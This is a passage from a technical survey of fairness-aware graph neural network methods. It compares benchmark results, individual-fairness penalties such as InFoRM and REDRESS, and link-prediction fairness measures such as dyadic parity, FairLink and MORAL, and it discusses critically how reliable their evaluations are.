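These assumptions fail in different ways on other graphs. If patients connect only to drugs, no patient has a neighbour of another gender, so FairSIN's correction is undefined. FairGNN's adversary could still work on the patients' embeddings alone, but Dai and Wang did not test such a graph.

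### The 2024 benchmark

Dong, Wang and colleagues (2024) made the broadest comparison of these methods in *A Benchmark for Fairness-Aware Graph Learning*. They tested ten methods on seven datasets, always on node classification with two classes. Seven methods aim at group fairness and three at individual fairness. Two of the datasets, AMiner-S and AMiner-L, were new. Both are co-authorship networks in which the sensitive attribute is the continent of a researcher's institution. Dong and colleagues tuned every method by grid search and ran it three times.

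The table gives AUC and then ΔSP, both in percent, for five of the seven datasets. "Memory" means the method ran out of memory.

| Method | Pokec-z | German | Credit | Bail | AMiner-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GCN | 64.2 / 10.4 | 67.4 / 32.4 | 62.6 / 20.6 | 84.6 / 8.5 | 86.8 / 6.8 |
| FairGNN | 69.5 / 2.1 | 52.9 / 14.2 | 56.7 / 2.5 | 92.9 / 7.5 | Memory |
| NIFTY | 62.6 / 2.5 | 62.9 / 0.3 | 61.9 / 12.5 | 85.6 / 7.9 | 86.6 / 5.9 |
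| EDITS | Memory | 60.0 / 0.2 | 61.1 / 10.7 | 92.3 / 7.4 | Memory |
| FairEdit | Memory | 56.3 / 3.2 | 62.5 / 2.0 | 82.0 / 7.4 | Memory |
| FairVGNN | 71.2 / 6.3 | 65.5 / 3.1 | 68.8 / 9.9 | 84.7 / 6.5 | Memory |
| Fairwalk | 64.9 / 0.6 | 54.1 / 3.4 | 55.5 / 6.2 | 72.1 / 4.7 | 88.7 / 4.3 |
| CrossWalk | 59.0 / 1.8 | 51.4 / 0.4 | 54.5 / 6.4 | 82.9 / 5.1 | 89.7 / 5.6 |

FairEdit is a GNN method that modifies edges. CrossWalk is a random-walk method like Fairwalk, and neither uses node features.

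No method was best on every dataset. Fairwalk had the lowest ΔSP on four of the seven, and Dong and colleagues recommend it and CrossWalk to users who care most about small gaps. On German and Credit, however, the two methods had AUCs between 51% and 56%, so close to chance that they had little opportunity to favour any group. On Bail, none of the five GNN methods lowered the plain GCN's ΔSP by more than two points. Some results were also very unstable. For example, FairGNN's ΔSP on Credit was 2.5%, with a standard deviation of 5.6 points.

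Fairness did not always cost accuracy. On Pokec-z, FairGNN and FairVGNN both had a higher AUC than the plain GCN and a smaller gap.

Four of the five GNN methods ran out of memory on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre processor: EDITS and FairEdit on four of the seven datasets each, FairVGNN on two and FairGNN on one. Only NIFTY finished on every dataset. The largest graph, AMiner-L, has 129,726 nodes, which is small compared with a commercial social network.

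Results for the same method also vary widely between papers. These are the ΔSP values that four papers report for Pokec-n, including a 2026 comparison by Lu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Subgraph Filtering for Fair Graph Neural Networks*:

| Source | Plain GCN | FairGNN |
|---|---|---|
| Dai and Wang | 9.6% | 0.8% |
| *FairSIN* | 3.8% | 3.3% |
| Dong and colleagues' benchmark | 14.7% | 8.1% |
| Lu and colleagues | 1.6% | 1.7% |

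FairGNN removed over 90% of the gap in its designers' experiment and none of it in the latest one, but the set-ups differed. Dai and Wang used 59 features and 500 labels, while *FairSIN* used 266 features. Lu and colleagues trained on half of the nodes and merged the working fields into two classes in their own way, and their plain GCN was 85% accurate instead of about 70%. A difference in ΔSP between papers is therefore weak evidence that one method beats another, even when the dataset has the same name.

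### Missing attributes and false positives

Much of the work since 2025 tries to reduce the need for access to sensitive attributes. *Fairness-Aware Graph Representation Learning with Limited Demographic Information* (2025) points out that most fair GNNs still assume this access during training, which privacy rules can forbid. Its method, FairGLite, has theoretical fairness guarantees when sensitive attribute data is incomplete.

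Other methods differ in how they handle missing attributes. *FairGU* (2026), a method for unlearning (removing the influence of particular data from a trained model), estimates them with a GCN, much as FairGNN does. *FairGE* (2026), a method for graph transformers, replaces them with zeros and then combines the attributes found at different distances from each node. This avoids guessing people's gender or region, a practice some might object to.

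*Grad2Fair* (2026) needs no demographic data for training. It builds on a finding that gradients, the adjustments that each training example produces in a model's weights, carry information about sensitive attributes. Researchers had tested that finding mainly on tabular data. An organisation with no demographic data could train the model but could not measure its ΔSP, which requires knowing the group of each person in the test set.

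A second line of work deals with models that approve almost everyone, as FairVGNN evidently did on the German dataset. *FairGSE* maximises the graph's structural entropy, roughly a measure of how disordered its connections are. It reports false positive rates 39% lower than those of earlier fair GNNs, with similar fairness gaps.

A reader could not detect the problem from accuracy alone. In Lu and colleagues' comparison, no method is more than 73% accurate on Credit, but about 78% of the people in that dataset did not default, so predicting "no default" for everyone would be more accurate than any of them. This is partly because the training gives extra weight to the rarer class, which can make a model more useful while lowering its accuracy.

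### Filtering edges

Lu and colleagues' own method, SF-GNN, weakens the edges most likely to spread information about the group. It flags an edge between nodes $i$ and $j$ if

$$B_{ij} = H_{ij} \wedge (U_{ij} \vee T_{ij})$$

where $H_{ij}$ means that both nodes belong to the same group, $U_{ij}$ that at least one of them is a hub with many edges, and $T_{ij}$ that they have a neighbour in common. During message passing, SF-GNN drops each flagged edge with probability $p$ and otherwise multiplies its message by $\gamma$, a number below 1. All other edges keep their full weight. The objective adds a penalty on the difference between the groups' average predicted probabilities, which increases gradually over the first 100 rounds of training.

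The filter is mild and not very selective. Lu and colleagues tried values of $p$ up to 0.3 and of $\gamma$ down to 0.7, so a flagged edge keeps at least 49% of its weight on average. If the filter flagged every same-group edge at the strongest setting, the same-group share of a neighbourhood would fall from 80% to 66%. In Pokec-n, where about 96% of edges join users from the same region, it would fall only to 92%. Roughly half of all nodes count as hubs, because the definition includes every node above a cut-off near the middle of the ranking by number of edges.

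SF-GNN had the lowest ΔSP of the 11 methods in the comparison on NBA and Pokec-n, but not on German, Credit or Income. Lu and colleagues tuned SF-GNN by grid search and mostly ran the other methods with their recommended settings, which favours SF-GNN. They also removed or changed one part at a time, with these effects on ΔSP:

| Version | NBA | Pokec-n | German | Credit | Income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
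| Full SF-GNN | 2.29% | 1.11% | 3.12% | 1.48% | 3.38% |
| Filter all same-group edges | 4.44% | 1.19% | 1.60% | 0.61% | 2.60% |
| Filter random edges | 7.43% | 1.06% | 2.12% | 1.18% | 3.25% |
| No filter | 9.20% | 1.42% | 1.74% | 1.06% | 2.88% |
| No fairness penalty | 6.54% | 0.57% | 4.47% | 8.91% | 21.84% |

Lu and colleagues' results don't support their conclusion well that the gains come from targeted filtering. Filtering random edges gave a smaller gap than the full method on four of the five datasets, though most of the differences are within the spread between runs. On Credit and Income, nearly all of the improvement came from the penalty, which needs no graph.

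The filter helped on NBA and Pokec-n, whose edges are real ties between people, but not on the three graphs that researchers built from tables, possibly because edges computed from a table add no information beyond the table. However, the difference on Pokec-n is only 0.3 points, and on the tiny NBA network most nearby settings of SF-GNN gave gaps between 4.8% and 9.3%, so the 2.29% gap may be partly luck.

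SF-GNN also depends on homophily, and Lu and colleagues leave heterophily, the tendency of connected nodes to differ, to future work. In a dating network, for example, most edges may join a man and a woman. The illustrative calculation gave the same separation for 20% same-group neighbours as for 80%, so such a network can expose gender as well as a homophilous one. SF-GNN would weaken the few same-group edges and make the neighbourhoods even more one-sided. FairSIN's edge-weighting variant would do the same by strengthening the edges between groups. Both formulas can run on such a graph, but they would probably increase the leakage they are meant to reduce.

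## How do individual fairness methods work, and for which tasks?

Individual fairness methods compare pairs of people rather than group averages. They start from a similarity matrix $S$, whose entry $S_{ij}$ measures how alike nodes $i$ and $j$ are, usually on a scale from 0 to 1.

### The similarity matrix

The methods take the definition of similarity as an input. *InFoRM* (Kang, He and colleagues, 2020), the first framework of this kind for graphs, accepts any symmetric similarity matrix without negative entries. Ideally, experts would fill in the matrix. For example, loan officers would judge whether two applicants pose the same risk. But nobody could do this by hand for Pokec-n, which has about 2.2 billion pairs of users.

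In experiments, researchers compute $S$ from the data instead, usually in one of two ways. Cosine similarity compares two nodes' features or their rows of the adjacency matrix. The Jaccard index divides the number of neighbours that two nodes share by the number of distinct neighbours they have between them. If two people have three friends each and share two of them, they have four distinct friends between them, so their Jaccard index is 2/4, or 0.5. The computed matrix can still be large. *GRAPHGINI* (Sirohi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) reports about 33 million similarity links for Pokec-n, 30 times the number of edges.

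### InFoRM: a penalty on differences

InFoRM uses a Lipschitz condition, a rule that limits how much outputs may differ for a given difference between inputs:

$$\lVert y_i - y_j \rVert^2 \leq \frac{\epsilon}{S_{ij}} \quad \text{for all } i, j$$

Here $y_i$ is the model's output for node $i$ and $\epsilon$ is a tolerance. The more alike two nodes are, the less their outputs may differ, and if $S_{ij}$ is zero, they may differ by any amount.

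Few models could satisfy this for every pair, so Kang and colleagues multiply both sides by $S_{ij}$ and add up all the pairs. Expanding the square gives

$$\sum_{i,j} S_{ij}\lVert y_i - y_j \rVert^2 = 2\sum_i d_i \lVert y_i \rVert^2 - 2\sum_{i,j} S_{ij}\, y_i \cdot y_j = 2\,\mathrm{Tr}(Y^\top L_S Y)$$

where $d_i$ is the sum of row $i$ of $S$, and $Y$ has one output per row. $L_S$ is the graph Laplacian, which has the sums $d_i$ on its diagonal and $-S_{ij}$ elsewhere. The trace $\mathrm{Tr}$ adds up a matrix's diagonal entries. The penalty is $\mathrm{Tr}(Y^\top L_S Y)$, which counts each pair once. Because it is a total, it can be low even if the model treats one pair very unequally.

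Suppose a bank's model gives Ana, Ben and Carl scores of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.3.

| Pair | Similarity | Difference in score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.225 |
| Ben and Carl | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.005 |
| Ana and Carl | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.036 |

The total is 0.266. The matrix form gives the same number:

$$L_S = \begin{pmatrix} 1.0 & -0.9 & -0.1 \\ -0.9 & 1.4 & -0.5 \\ -0.1 & -0.5 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad y^\top L_S\, y = 0.266$$

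Ana and Ben account for 85% of the penalty, although Ana's and Carl's scores are further apart.

InFoRM can lower the penalty at three points:

- **The result.** Given the original outputs $\bar{Y}$, it solves $(I + \alpha L_S)Y^* = \bar{Y}$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. With $\alpha = 1$, the three scores become 0.70, 0.51 and 0.39, and the penalty falls to 0.049. If the bank approves everyone above 0.5, Ben now gets a loan.
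- **The model.** It adds $\alpha\,\mathrm{Tr}(Y^\top L_S Y)$ to the training objective.
- **The graph.** It looks for a new adjacency matrix that is close to the old one but leads to a lower penalty. This is slow because the model has to be solved again after each change to the edges.

The penalty is zero if everyone gets the same score, and a very large $\alpha$ would give all three people 0.53. It also depends on the scale of the outputs, so halving every score cuts the penalty to a quarter without changing anyone's rank. A low penalty is therefore weak evidence of fairness unless the outputs are on a fixed scale and still separate people who differ.

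Kang and colleagues tested InFoRM without a GNN on three tasks: ranking nodes with PageRank, spectral clustering, and link prediction with LINE, an embedding method. They used two co-authorship networks, two social networks and a protein network. For PageRank with Jaccard similarity, the penalty fell by 48% to 62% when they changed the model, 27% to 37% when they corrected the result, and 2% to 43% when they changed the graph. On one co-authorship network, changing the graph took about 157 times as long as changing the model. For link prediction, correcting the embeddings cut the penalty by 72% to 95%, and the AUC fell by at most 1.1 points. Changing the model was less reliable for link prediction, and cut the penalty by only 0.6% on the Twitch network.

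### REDRESS: preserving rankings

A fixed limit on distances is hard to set because inputs and outputs have different units. Dong, Kang and colleagues also point out in *Individual Fairness for Graph Neural Networks* that the same limit can exclude one person's closest match as too far away while accepting another person's second most distant match. Their method, REDRESS, compares rankings instead. For each node, ranking the other nodes by their similarity to it in $S$ should give the same order as ranking them by how similar their outputs are to its output.

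A ranking changes in jumps, so gradient-based training cannot optimise it directly. REDRESS instead considers pairs of nodes $j$ and $m$ from the viewpoint of node $i$, and computes the probability that the model places $j$ closer than $m$:

$$\hat{P}_{jm} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha(\hat{s}_{ij} - \hat{s}_{im})}}$$

where $\hat{s}$ is the similarity of two outputs. The target is 1 if $S_{ij}$ is larger than $S_{im}$, 0 if it is smaller and 0.5 for a tie. The loss penalises the mismatch and gives more weight to pairs whose order matters more for the final score. To save time, REDRESS considers only the $k$ nodes whose outputs are closest to node $i$'s. The number of comparisons then grows with $nk^2$ instead of $n^3$ for $n$ nodes, but a similar node outside those $k$ exerts no direct pull.

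The score is NDCG@k, a standard measure of ranking quality. It adds up the true similarities of the top $k$ nodes, dividing the one in position $r$ by $\log_2(r+1)$, and then divides the total by the best possible total. In the example, Ben should be closer to Ana (0.9) than to Carl (0.5), but his score is closer to Carl's. His NDCG@2 is

$$\frac{0.5 + 0.9/1.58}{0.9 + 0.5/1.58} \approx 0.88$$

InFoRM's correction reduces the penalty by 82%, but Ben's new score of 0.51 is still closer to Carl's 0.39 than to Ana's 0.70.

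REDRESS was the first of these methods designed for GNNs. It was tested on node classification in one citation network and two co-authorship networks, and on link prediction in three social networks. It had the highest NDCG@10 in all 24 comparisons. With a GCN and feature similarity, the score rose from 34.8% to 43.6% on the physics co-authorship network, while accuracy fell from 94.8% to 94.6%. For link prediction on Facebook, the score rose from 23.1% to 29.6%. Some relative gains are less meaningful. With edge-based similarity, the physics network's score improved by 23%, but only from 1.6% to 1.9%, so the rankings still had almost nothing in common.

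### GUIDE: equal fairness across groups

InFoRM and REDRESS don't use a sensitive attribute, so they cannot tell whether the remaining unfairness falls mostly on one group. Song, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *GUIDE*, try to equalise the level of individual fairness across groups. The measure is called group disparity of individual fairness (GDIF). For two groups it is

$$\mathrm{GDIF} = \max\left(\frac{B_1}{B_2}, \frac{B_2}{B_1}\right)$$

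where $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the groups' penalties. If the penalty is 4 for women and 2 for men, GDIF is 2. The ideal value is 1. With more than two groups, the measure adds up the ratios for all pairs of groups.

GDIF does not measure approval rates. A company that gave every man a score near 0.9 and every woman a score near 0.1 could have a GDIF of 1. GDIF can also improve when the better-treated group gets worse treatment, so GUIDE lowers the overall penalty too.

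### The benchmark's results

Dong and colleagues' 2024 benchmark compared the three methods on node classification, using the same seven datasets as for group fairness. The table shows the results for three of those datasets. The benchmark seems to report GDIF multiplied by 100, so the table shows its GDIF values divided by 100.

| Dataset | Measure | Plain GNN | InFoRM | REDRESS | GUIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
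| Pokec-z | AUC | 66.5% | 60.5% | 62.3% | 63.6% |
| | Penalty | 2,500,000 | 910 | 200,000 | 1,800 |
| | NDCG@10 | 44.6% | 48.8% | 54.3% | 49.0% |
| | GDIF | 1.12 | 1.18 | 1.68 | 1.09 |
| Pokec-n | AUC | 67.6% | 64.1% | 64.7% | 60.4% |
| | Penalty | 5,500 | 3,400 | 190,000 | 4,000 |
| | NDCG@10 | 37.0% | 44.1% | 48.5% | 47.3% |
| | GDIF | 2.32 | 1.16 | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| Bail | AUC | 82.5% | 79.7% | 69.5% | 75.1% |
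| | Penalty | 12,000,000 | 4,700 | 26,000 | 110,000 |
| | NDCG@10 | 15.3% | 19.8% | 25.3% | 21.5% |
| | GDIF | 1.13 | 1.13 | 1.10 | 1.04 |

Each method scored best on the measure it optimises, on every dataset where it finished running. But improving one measure could worsen another. On Pokec-n, for example, REDRESS raised the penalty to about 35 times that of the plain GNN.

The penalties are hard to interpret. The plain GNN's penalty is about 450 times higher on Pokec-z than on Pokec-n, although the two networks are similar in size and come from the same website. A difference in the scale of the outputs could explain this. InFoRM's penalties also vary so much between runs that on four of the seven datasets their standard deviation is larger than their mean.

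The methods did worse on the two AMiner co-authorship networks. REDRESS ran out of memory on both, and GUIDE ran out on the larger one. InFoRM finished on the larger one, but its AUC was 73.7%, compared with 88.2% for the plain GNN. On both networks, the plain GNN had a higher NDCG@10 than any fairness method that finished.

### Combining individual and group fairness

Group fairness and individual fairness can conflict. If a smaller share of one group has good credit records, a bank that approves both groups at the same rate must treat people with the same record differently.

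*Bridging the Fairness Divide* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2024) introduces FairGI, which avoids much of the conflict by applying InFoRM's penalty only to pairs within the same group. FairGI also trains against an adversary, much as FairGNN does. To reduce ΔEO, it adds a term for people whose true label is positive. On Pokec-n, FairGI had a ΔSP of 0.6% and a penalty of 67, compared with 0.9% and 192 for FairGNN. FairGI's accuracy was one point lower.

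This solution drops the comparison that matters most in many discrimination cases, between a man and a woman with the same qualifications. Zhan and colleagues report that the penalty over all pairs also fell. On the NBA network, it fell from 17.9 for a GCN to 0.08, with no loss of accuracy. But shrinking all the outputs by a factor of 15 would reduce the penalty nearly as much, so the drop doesn't prove that similar players were treated more similarly.

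GraphGini, from Sirohi and colleagues, uses a measure without this problem. It adapts the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality:

$$\mathrm{Gini} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} S_{ij}\lVert z_i - z_j \rVert_1}{2n\sum_i \lVert z_i \rVert_1}$$

where $z_i$ is the embedding of node $i$ and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ adds up absolute values. Scaling all the embeddings leaves the Gini coefficient unchanged. Like GUIDE, GraphGini also tries to equalise individual fairness across groups, so its "group fairness" is not statistical parity. It sets the weights of its three objectives automatically.

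However, GraphGini doesn't minimise the Gini coefficient directly, because the formula isn't differentiable everywhere. It minimises InFoRM's penalty, which Sirohi and colleagues say is an upper bound on the coefficient. That isn't always true. Halving Ana, Ben and Carl's original scores lowers the penalty from 0.266 to 0.067 but leaves the coefficient at 0.117, which is now above the penalty. The method may still work well in practice. With a GCN on Pokec-n, it halved GUIDE's penalty, from 55,000 to 28,000, at about the same AUC, but smaller scores can also lower this penalty.

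### Working with partial similarity information

*FairExpand* (December 2025) addresses the cost of the similarity matrix. Its method needs similarities for only some pairs and alternates between two steps:

1. Train a GNN with InFoRM's penalty on the known similar pairs.
2. Use the resulting embeddings to predict further similar pairs, and add the most probable ones to the matrix along with some random pairs.

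Without the random pairs, the predictor would add links almost only between nodes that already have one. It must also treat a pair's missing similarity as unknown, because the two nodes may still be alike.

*FairExpand* tested the method on node classification with six graphs. On Coauthor, the penalty fell from 32,624 for a plain GCN to 2,780, compared with 8,021 for InFoRM with the same partial information. The F1 score fell from 0.92 to 0.78, compared with 0.88 for InFoRM. On Pubmed, the penalty fell from 2,094 to 1,425, and the F1 score fell by only 0.01.

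Some of the improvement may come from making all nodes' outputs more alike, because the method penalises differences between random pairs, most of which are probably not similar. Without the random pairs, the penalty on Coauthor was 5,141 and the F1 score was 0.82. On Flickr, the full method cut the penalty from 10,506 to 41 while the F1 score fell from 0.51 to 0.42, as one would expect if the model gave nearly every node the same answer. No experts took part in these experiments. The similarities came from node features, and the researchers hid most of them.

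### Testing for individual unfairness

A simpler test, which needs no similarity matrix, changes only a person's protected attribute, such as gender, and checks whether the prediction changes. Researchers have built several tools that search for cases where it does in models for tabular data. Nasiri (2025), in *Testing Individual Fairness in Graph Neural Networks*, reviewed 136 papers on individual fairness and found no fairness testing research specific to GNNs. Nasiri plans to fill this gap in a doctoral project, using test cases that preserve each node's number of edges and the make-up of its neighbourhood.

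The test has the same limitation as NIFTY's counterfactuals, since a GNN can pass it and still infer gender from a person's friends. A better test would also change the friends and features that depend on gender, but that requires a causal model of how gender affects them.

### When the similarity matrix is biased

If past discrimination has affected the features, a similarity computed from them will reflect that discrimination. Suppose a company promoted men faster than equally able women. Their job titles would then differ, which would lower their computed similarity, and the penalty would allow the model to treat them differently. Sirohi and colleagues remove the sensitive attribute before computing feature similarity, but job title would still affect the result.

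Sium, Li and Varshney, in *Individual Fairness in Graphs Using Local and Global Structural Information*, criticize earlier work for considering only node features and ignoring bias in the graph's structure. REDRESS and InFoRM did use similarities based on edges, such as the Jaccard index. Zhang, Yuan and Pan (2023), in *Unraveling Privacy Risks of Individual Fairness in Graph Neural Networks*, prove that this index is zero for any two nodes more than two steps apart. In a segregated network, most pairs from different groups are likely to be that far apart, so a fairness penalty based on the index would ignore them however similar their records are. Zhang and colleagues also show that the penalty pulls the predictions for connected people closer together, which can help an attacker infer private ties.

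One way to address bias in the similarity matrix $S$ is to have experts judge similarity, as the original idea of individual fairness assumes. *FairExpand* could reduce the number of judgments needed, but experts can share the biases in the data, and its predictor would then spread those biases to more pairs. Adding a group fairness requirement, as FairGI does, can limit the harm from a biased $S$, but it doesn't correct $S$ and requires sensitive attributes. It seems best to treat the choice of $S$ as a policy decision and to check whether the results hold under a different choice.

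### What depends on the type of graph

All the experiments above used graphs with one node type, and most covered node classification.

| Method | Sensitive attribute | Tasks tested |
|---|---|---|
| InFoRM | Not needed | Node ranking, clustering, link prediction; node classification in later comparisons |
| REDRESS | Not needed | Node classification, link prediction |
| GUIDE | Needed | Node classification |
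| FairGI | Needed for some nodes | Node classification |
| GraphGini | Needed | Node classification |
| FairExpand | Not needed | Node classification |

InFoRM's penalty uses only outputs and a similarity matrix, so its formula doesn't depend on the graph type, but similarity can be hard to define. In a graph of users and films, two users can be similar because they rated the same films, and one can apply the penalty only to pairs of users. Similarity between a user and a film has no obvious meaning for fairness. Cosine similarity is usually undefined for such a pair because users and films have different features. The Jaccard index can be misleading because many GNNs count each node as its own neighbour, which makes a user similar to every film they rated.

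In a temporal graph, someone must also decide whether to compare Ana today with Ben today or with Ben at the same stage of his career. The same question arises in dynamic financial networks. If lending rules or interest rates have changed since Ben was at that stage, treating the two alike may not be fair.

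## What does fairness mean in link prediction?

Node classification gives an outcome to each person, so a fairness measure can compare people. Link prediction instead gives an outcome to a pair of people. For example, if a professional network suggests that Ana connect with Ben, the suggestion may help both of them. Ana and Ben each have a gender, but measuring group fairness first requires defining a sensitive attribute for the pair.

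### From people to pairs

Dyadic fairness uses the simplest answer, which is whether the two people belong to the same group. It requires that a model predict links at equal rates within groups and between groups. The statistical parity gap becomes

$$\Delta_{SP} = |P(\hat{y}_{uv}=1 \mid s_u = s_v) - P(\hat{y}_{uv}=1 \mid s_u \neq s_v)|$$

where $\hat{y}_{uv}$ is 1 if the model predicts a link between $u$ and $v$. Liu, Chen and Imani (2024), in *Promoting Fairness in Link Prediction with Graph Enhancement*, also use ΔEO for pairs, which is the same difference among pairs that really have a link. Many experiments compare average predicted probabilities instead of rates.

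The usual argument for dyadic fairness is that contacts bring opportunities. *Breaking the Dyadic Barrier* (Mattos, Lina and Silva, 2025) cites a model-based estimate that white women receive 33% fewer job leads on average, because men's closed circles pass on more leads. A recommender that reproduces homophily would preserve these circles.

As with loans, a perfect predictor has a ΔEO of zero but can still violate parity. If a network has two groups of equal size and 95% of its edges join members of the same group, a perfect predictor would link within-group pairs about 19 times as often as between-group pairs. A model can only satisfy dyadic parity there by departing from the existing pattern of edges.

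### Changing the walks, the edges or the training

Fairwalk and CrossWalk modify node2vec's random walks rather than a GNN. Each walk moves repeatedly from a node to a neighbour, and nodes that often appear on the same walks get similar embeddings. A classifier then predicts links from these embeddings. At each step, Fairwalk (2019) picks a group at random from those among the node's neighbours, then picks a neighbour from that group. If someone has nine friends from their own group and one from another, the chance of moving to the other group rises from 10% to 50%. Fairwalk changes nothing for a person whose friends all belong to one group. CrossWalk addresses this by also giving more weight to edges near the boundary between groups, which draws walks towards it.

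Marey, Viard and Laclau (2026), in *k-hop Fairness*, compared both methods with plain node2vec. The table shows AUC and then dyadic ΔSP.

| Network | Sensitive attribute | Node2vec | Fairwalk | CrossWalk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polblogs (political blogs) | Left or right | 76% / 35% | 67% / 14% | 68% / 13% |
| Pokec (a small sample) | Region | 79% / 16% | 77% / 13% | 79% / 15% |
| Citeseer (research network) | Research field | 74% / 17% | 80% / 17% | 52% / 0% |
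| Facebook | Gender | 93% / 1% | 92% / 1% | 57% / 0% |

Both methods cut the gap by more than half on Polblogs but lowered AUC by eight or nine points. CrossWalk's gaps of zero on Citeseer and Facebook are weak evidence that it improves fairness, because its predictions there were close to random guessing. Facebook is also a poor test because plain node2vec already has almost no gap there.

Before training, FairDrop removes edges at random, with a higher probability for edges that join members of the same group. Suppose 80% of edges are same-group, and FairDrop keeps a quarter of those and three quarters of the others. The same-group share falls to 57%, but 65% of all edges are gone. A designer can set the removal rates to keep more of the graph's information in exchange for less mixing between groups, or the reverse.

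The paper that introduced dyadic fairness also proposed FairAdj, which works during training. FairAdj uses a variational graph autoencoder (VGAE), which computes node embeddings with a GNN and scores a link by the dot product of its two nodes' embeddings. FairAdj also learns new weights for the adjacency matrix, with a penalty on the dyadic gap, so it can reduce the influence of an edge that widens the gap without removing the edge.

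Like FairGNN, FLIP trains its model against an adversary, although Chen and colleagues list both methods under post-processing. FLIP's measure of success is the fall in modularity, which is the share of edges within groups minus the share expected if edges were random. If 80% of edges are within groups and the expected share is 50%, the modularity is 0.3.

### FairLink and later work

FairLink, the method of Liu and colleagues, builds a new graph on which any ordinary link predictor can train. It starts from a synthetic graph of the same size with random links, and at each training step $t$ it compares the gradients that the two graphs produce in a predictor with weights $\theta_t$. Leaving out a penalty on large weights, the objective is

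$$\min_{G_f} \sum_t \Big[ D\big(\nabla_{\theta_t} L(G),\, \nabla_{\theta_t} L(G_f)\big) + \alpha L_{\text{fair}} \Big]$$

Here $G$ is the original graph, $G_f$ is the new one, $L$ is the prediction error, and $L_{\text{fair}}$ is the dyadic gap in average predicted probability. $D$ compares both the direction and size of the gradients by adding their cosine distance to a multiple of their Euclidean distance. If the gradients match throughout training, a predictor trained on $G_f$ ends up with nearly the same weights as one trained on $G$.

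The journal version of *Promoting fairness in link prediction with graph enhancement* gives these results, again with AUC first and dyadic ΔSP second:

| Method | Pubmed (topic) | DBLP (continent) | Google+ (gender) | Facebook (gender) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGAE | 96.2% / 20.9% | 90.8% / 7.4% | 94.9% / 6.4% | 94.7% / 2.0% |
| Node2vec | 93.3% / 19.1% | 83.2% / 8.4% | 88.7% / 7.9% | 90.6% / 1.7% |
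| Fairwalk | 91.4% / 18.4% | 88.4% / 9.9% | 93.0% / 5.6% | 91.6% / 2.0% |
| FairAdj | 90.5% / 14.7% | 84.5% / 3.6% | 93.4% / 3.8% | 92.5% / 1.8% |
| FLIP | 87.4% / 15.4% | 78.1% / 6.3% | 81.9% / 1.2% | 83.0% / 1.2% |
| FairLink | 95.2% / 5.4% | 88.7% / 1.3% | 94.4% / 1.4% | 93.7% / 0.8% |

Liu and colleagues write that FairLink had the best balance of accuracy and fairness but was not always the fairest. FLIP had a slightly lower ΔSP on Google+, and FairAdj had a lower ΔEO on Facebook (1.3% against 1.6%). The comparison favours FairLink, because Liu and colleagues searched a grid of 1,100 settings for it on each dataset but ran the other methods with settings from earlier papers. Many gaps also varied widely between runs. The VGAE's gap on Pubmed, for example, had a standard deviation of 12.5 points.

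FairLink's main attraction is that one fair graph should be usable for training many models, but this worked only partly on DBLP. Liu and colleagues built the fair graph with GraphSAGE and then trained other models on it. A GAT had a ΔSP of 3.3%, but a VGAE had 7.4%, the same as a VGAE trained on the original graph. The VGAE trained on the fair graph had a better ΔEO than the one trained on the original (5.2% instead of 8.5%) but a lower AUC (86.2% instead of 90.8%).

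A platform that wants to change its real network can't use a synthetic graph, because users won't give up friends to improve a fairness statistic. FairGuide, the method in *Let's Grow an Unbiased Community* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), therefore only adds links, up to a fixed number. It finds communities in the graph and picks the new links that would most weaken the association between community and sensitive attribute. It aims to make later tasks on the same graph fairer, so it doesn't measure dyadic fairness.

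Lu and colleagues motivate this with a network of over 30,000 GitHub developers, in which the sensitive attribute is whether a developer's country is developed or developing. They added 4% more edges and trained a GCN to predict which developers are popular. Adding edges from an ordinary link predictor lowered the node-level ΔSP from 12.5% to 11.9%, a smaller improvement than adding random edges, which lowered it to 11.0%.

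They also prove that removing the association between community and the sensitive attribute limits the bias in other predictions, but the limit is loose. A prediction that has a correlation of 0.9 with community can still have a correlation of up to 0.44 with the sensitive attribute.

### How a zero gap can hide a disadvantage

Dyadic ΔSP merges two kinds of within-group pairs. Suppose groups A and B have 100 members each, and a model predicts links at these rates:

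| Pair | Rate of predicted links |
|---|---|
| A–A | 0.30 |
| B–B | 0.10 |
| A–B | 0.20 |

Suppose groups A and B have 100 members each, and a model predicts links for a fraction 0.30 of A–A pairs, 0.10 of B–B pairs and 0.20 of A–B pairs. There are equally many A–A and B–B pairs, so the average rate within groups is 0.20. The rate between groups is also 0.20, so the gap between the two rates is zero. Yet a member of A gets about 50 predicted links and a member of B about 30.

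Unequal group sizes make the problem worse. If A has 900 members and B has 100, only 1.2% of within-group pairs are B–B. Changing the model's predictions from no links within B to every possible link would change ΔSP by no more than 0.012. The measure is therefore least sensitive to small minorities, the groups that most often need protection.

The gap can also be tiny because the model predicts few links. A network of 1,000 people in two equal groups has 249,500 within-group pairs. If a recommender suggested 1,000 new links, all within groups, its ΔSP would be only 0.4%. Experiments partly avoid this problem by testing on a sample with many real links, but a company would still face it if it computed the gap over all possible pairs.

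Reporting the three rates separately would reveal the disadvantage in the table above, but not a problem with how the pairs are ranked. Users mostly look at the top of a list, and a model can put all the A–A pairs there without changing any rate.

### MORAL: fairness in a ranked list

Mattos and colleagues raise both objections and propose a measure that covers them. It treats A–A, B–B and A–B pairs as separate types and compares their shares in a ranked list with a target $\pi$, which is normally their shares among the existing edges. The measure is called NDKL, for normalised cumulative KL-divergence:

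$$\text{NDKL} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{1}{\log_2(k+1)}\, D_{KL}\big(\hat{\pi}_k \,\|\, \pi\big)$$

Here $\hat{\pi}_k$ contains the shares of the three types among the top $k$ pairs, $D_{KL}$ measures how far these shares are from the target, and $Z$ is the sum of the weights. The weights decrease down the list, so an imbalance near the top counts most. A lower score is better, but a score of zero is impossible in practice because the top position holds only one type of pair.

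The paper's method, MORAL, trains three link predictors, one for each type of pair. It then builds the list one pair at a time. It chooses the type that brings each type's share of the list so far closest to the target, and adds the highest-scoring remaining pair of that type. With a target of 50% A–A, 30% B–B and 20% A–B, the list begins A–A, B–B, A–B, A–A.

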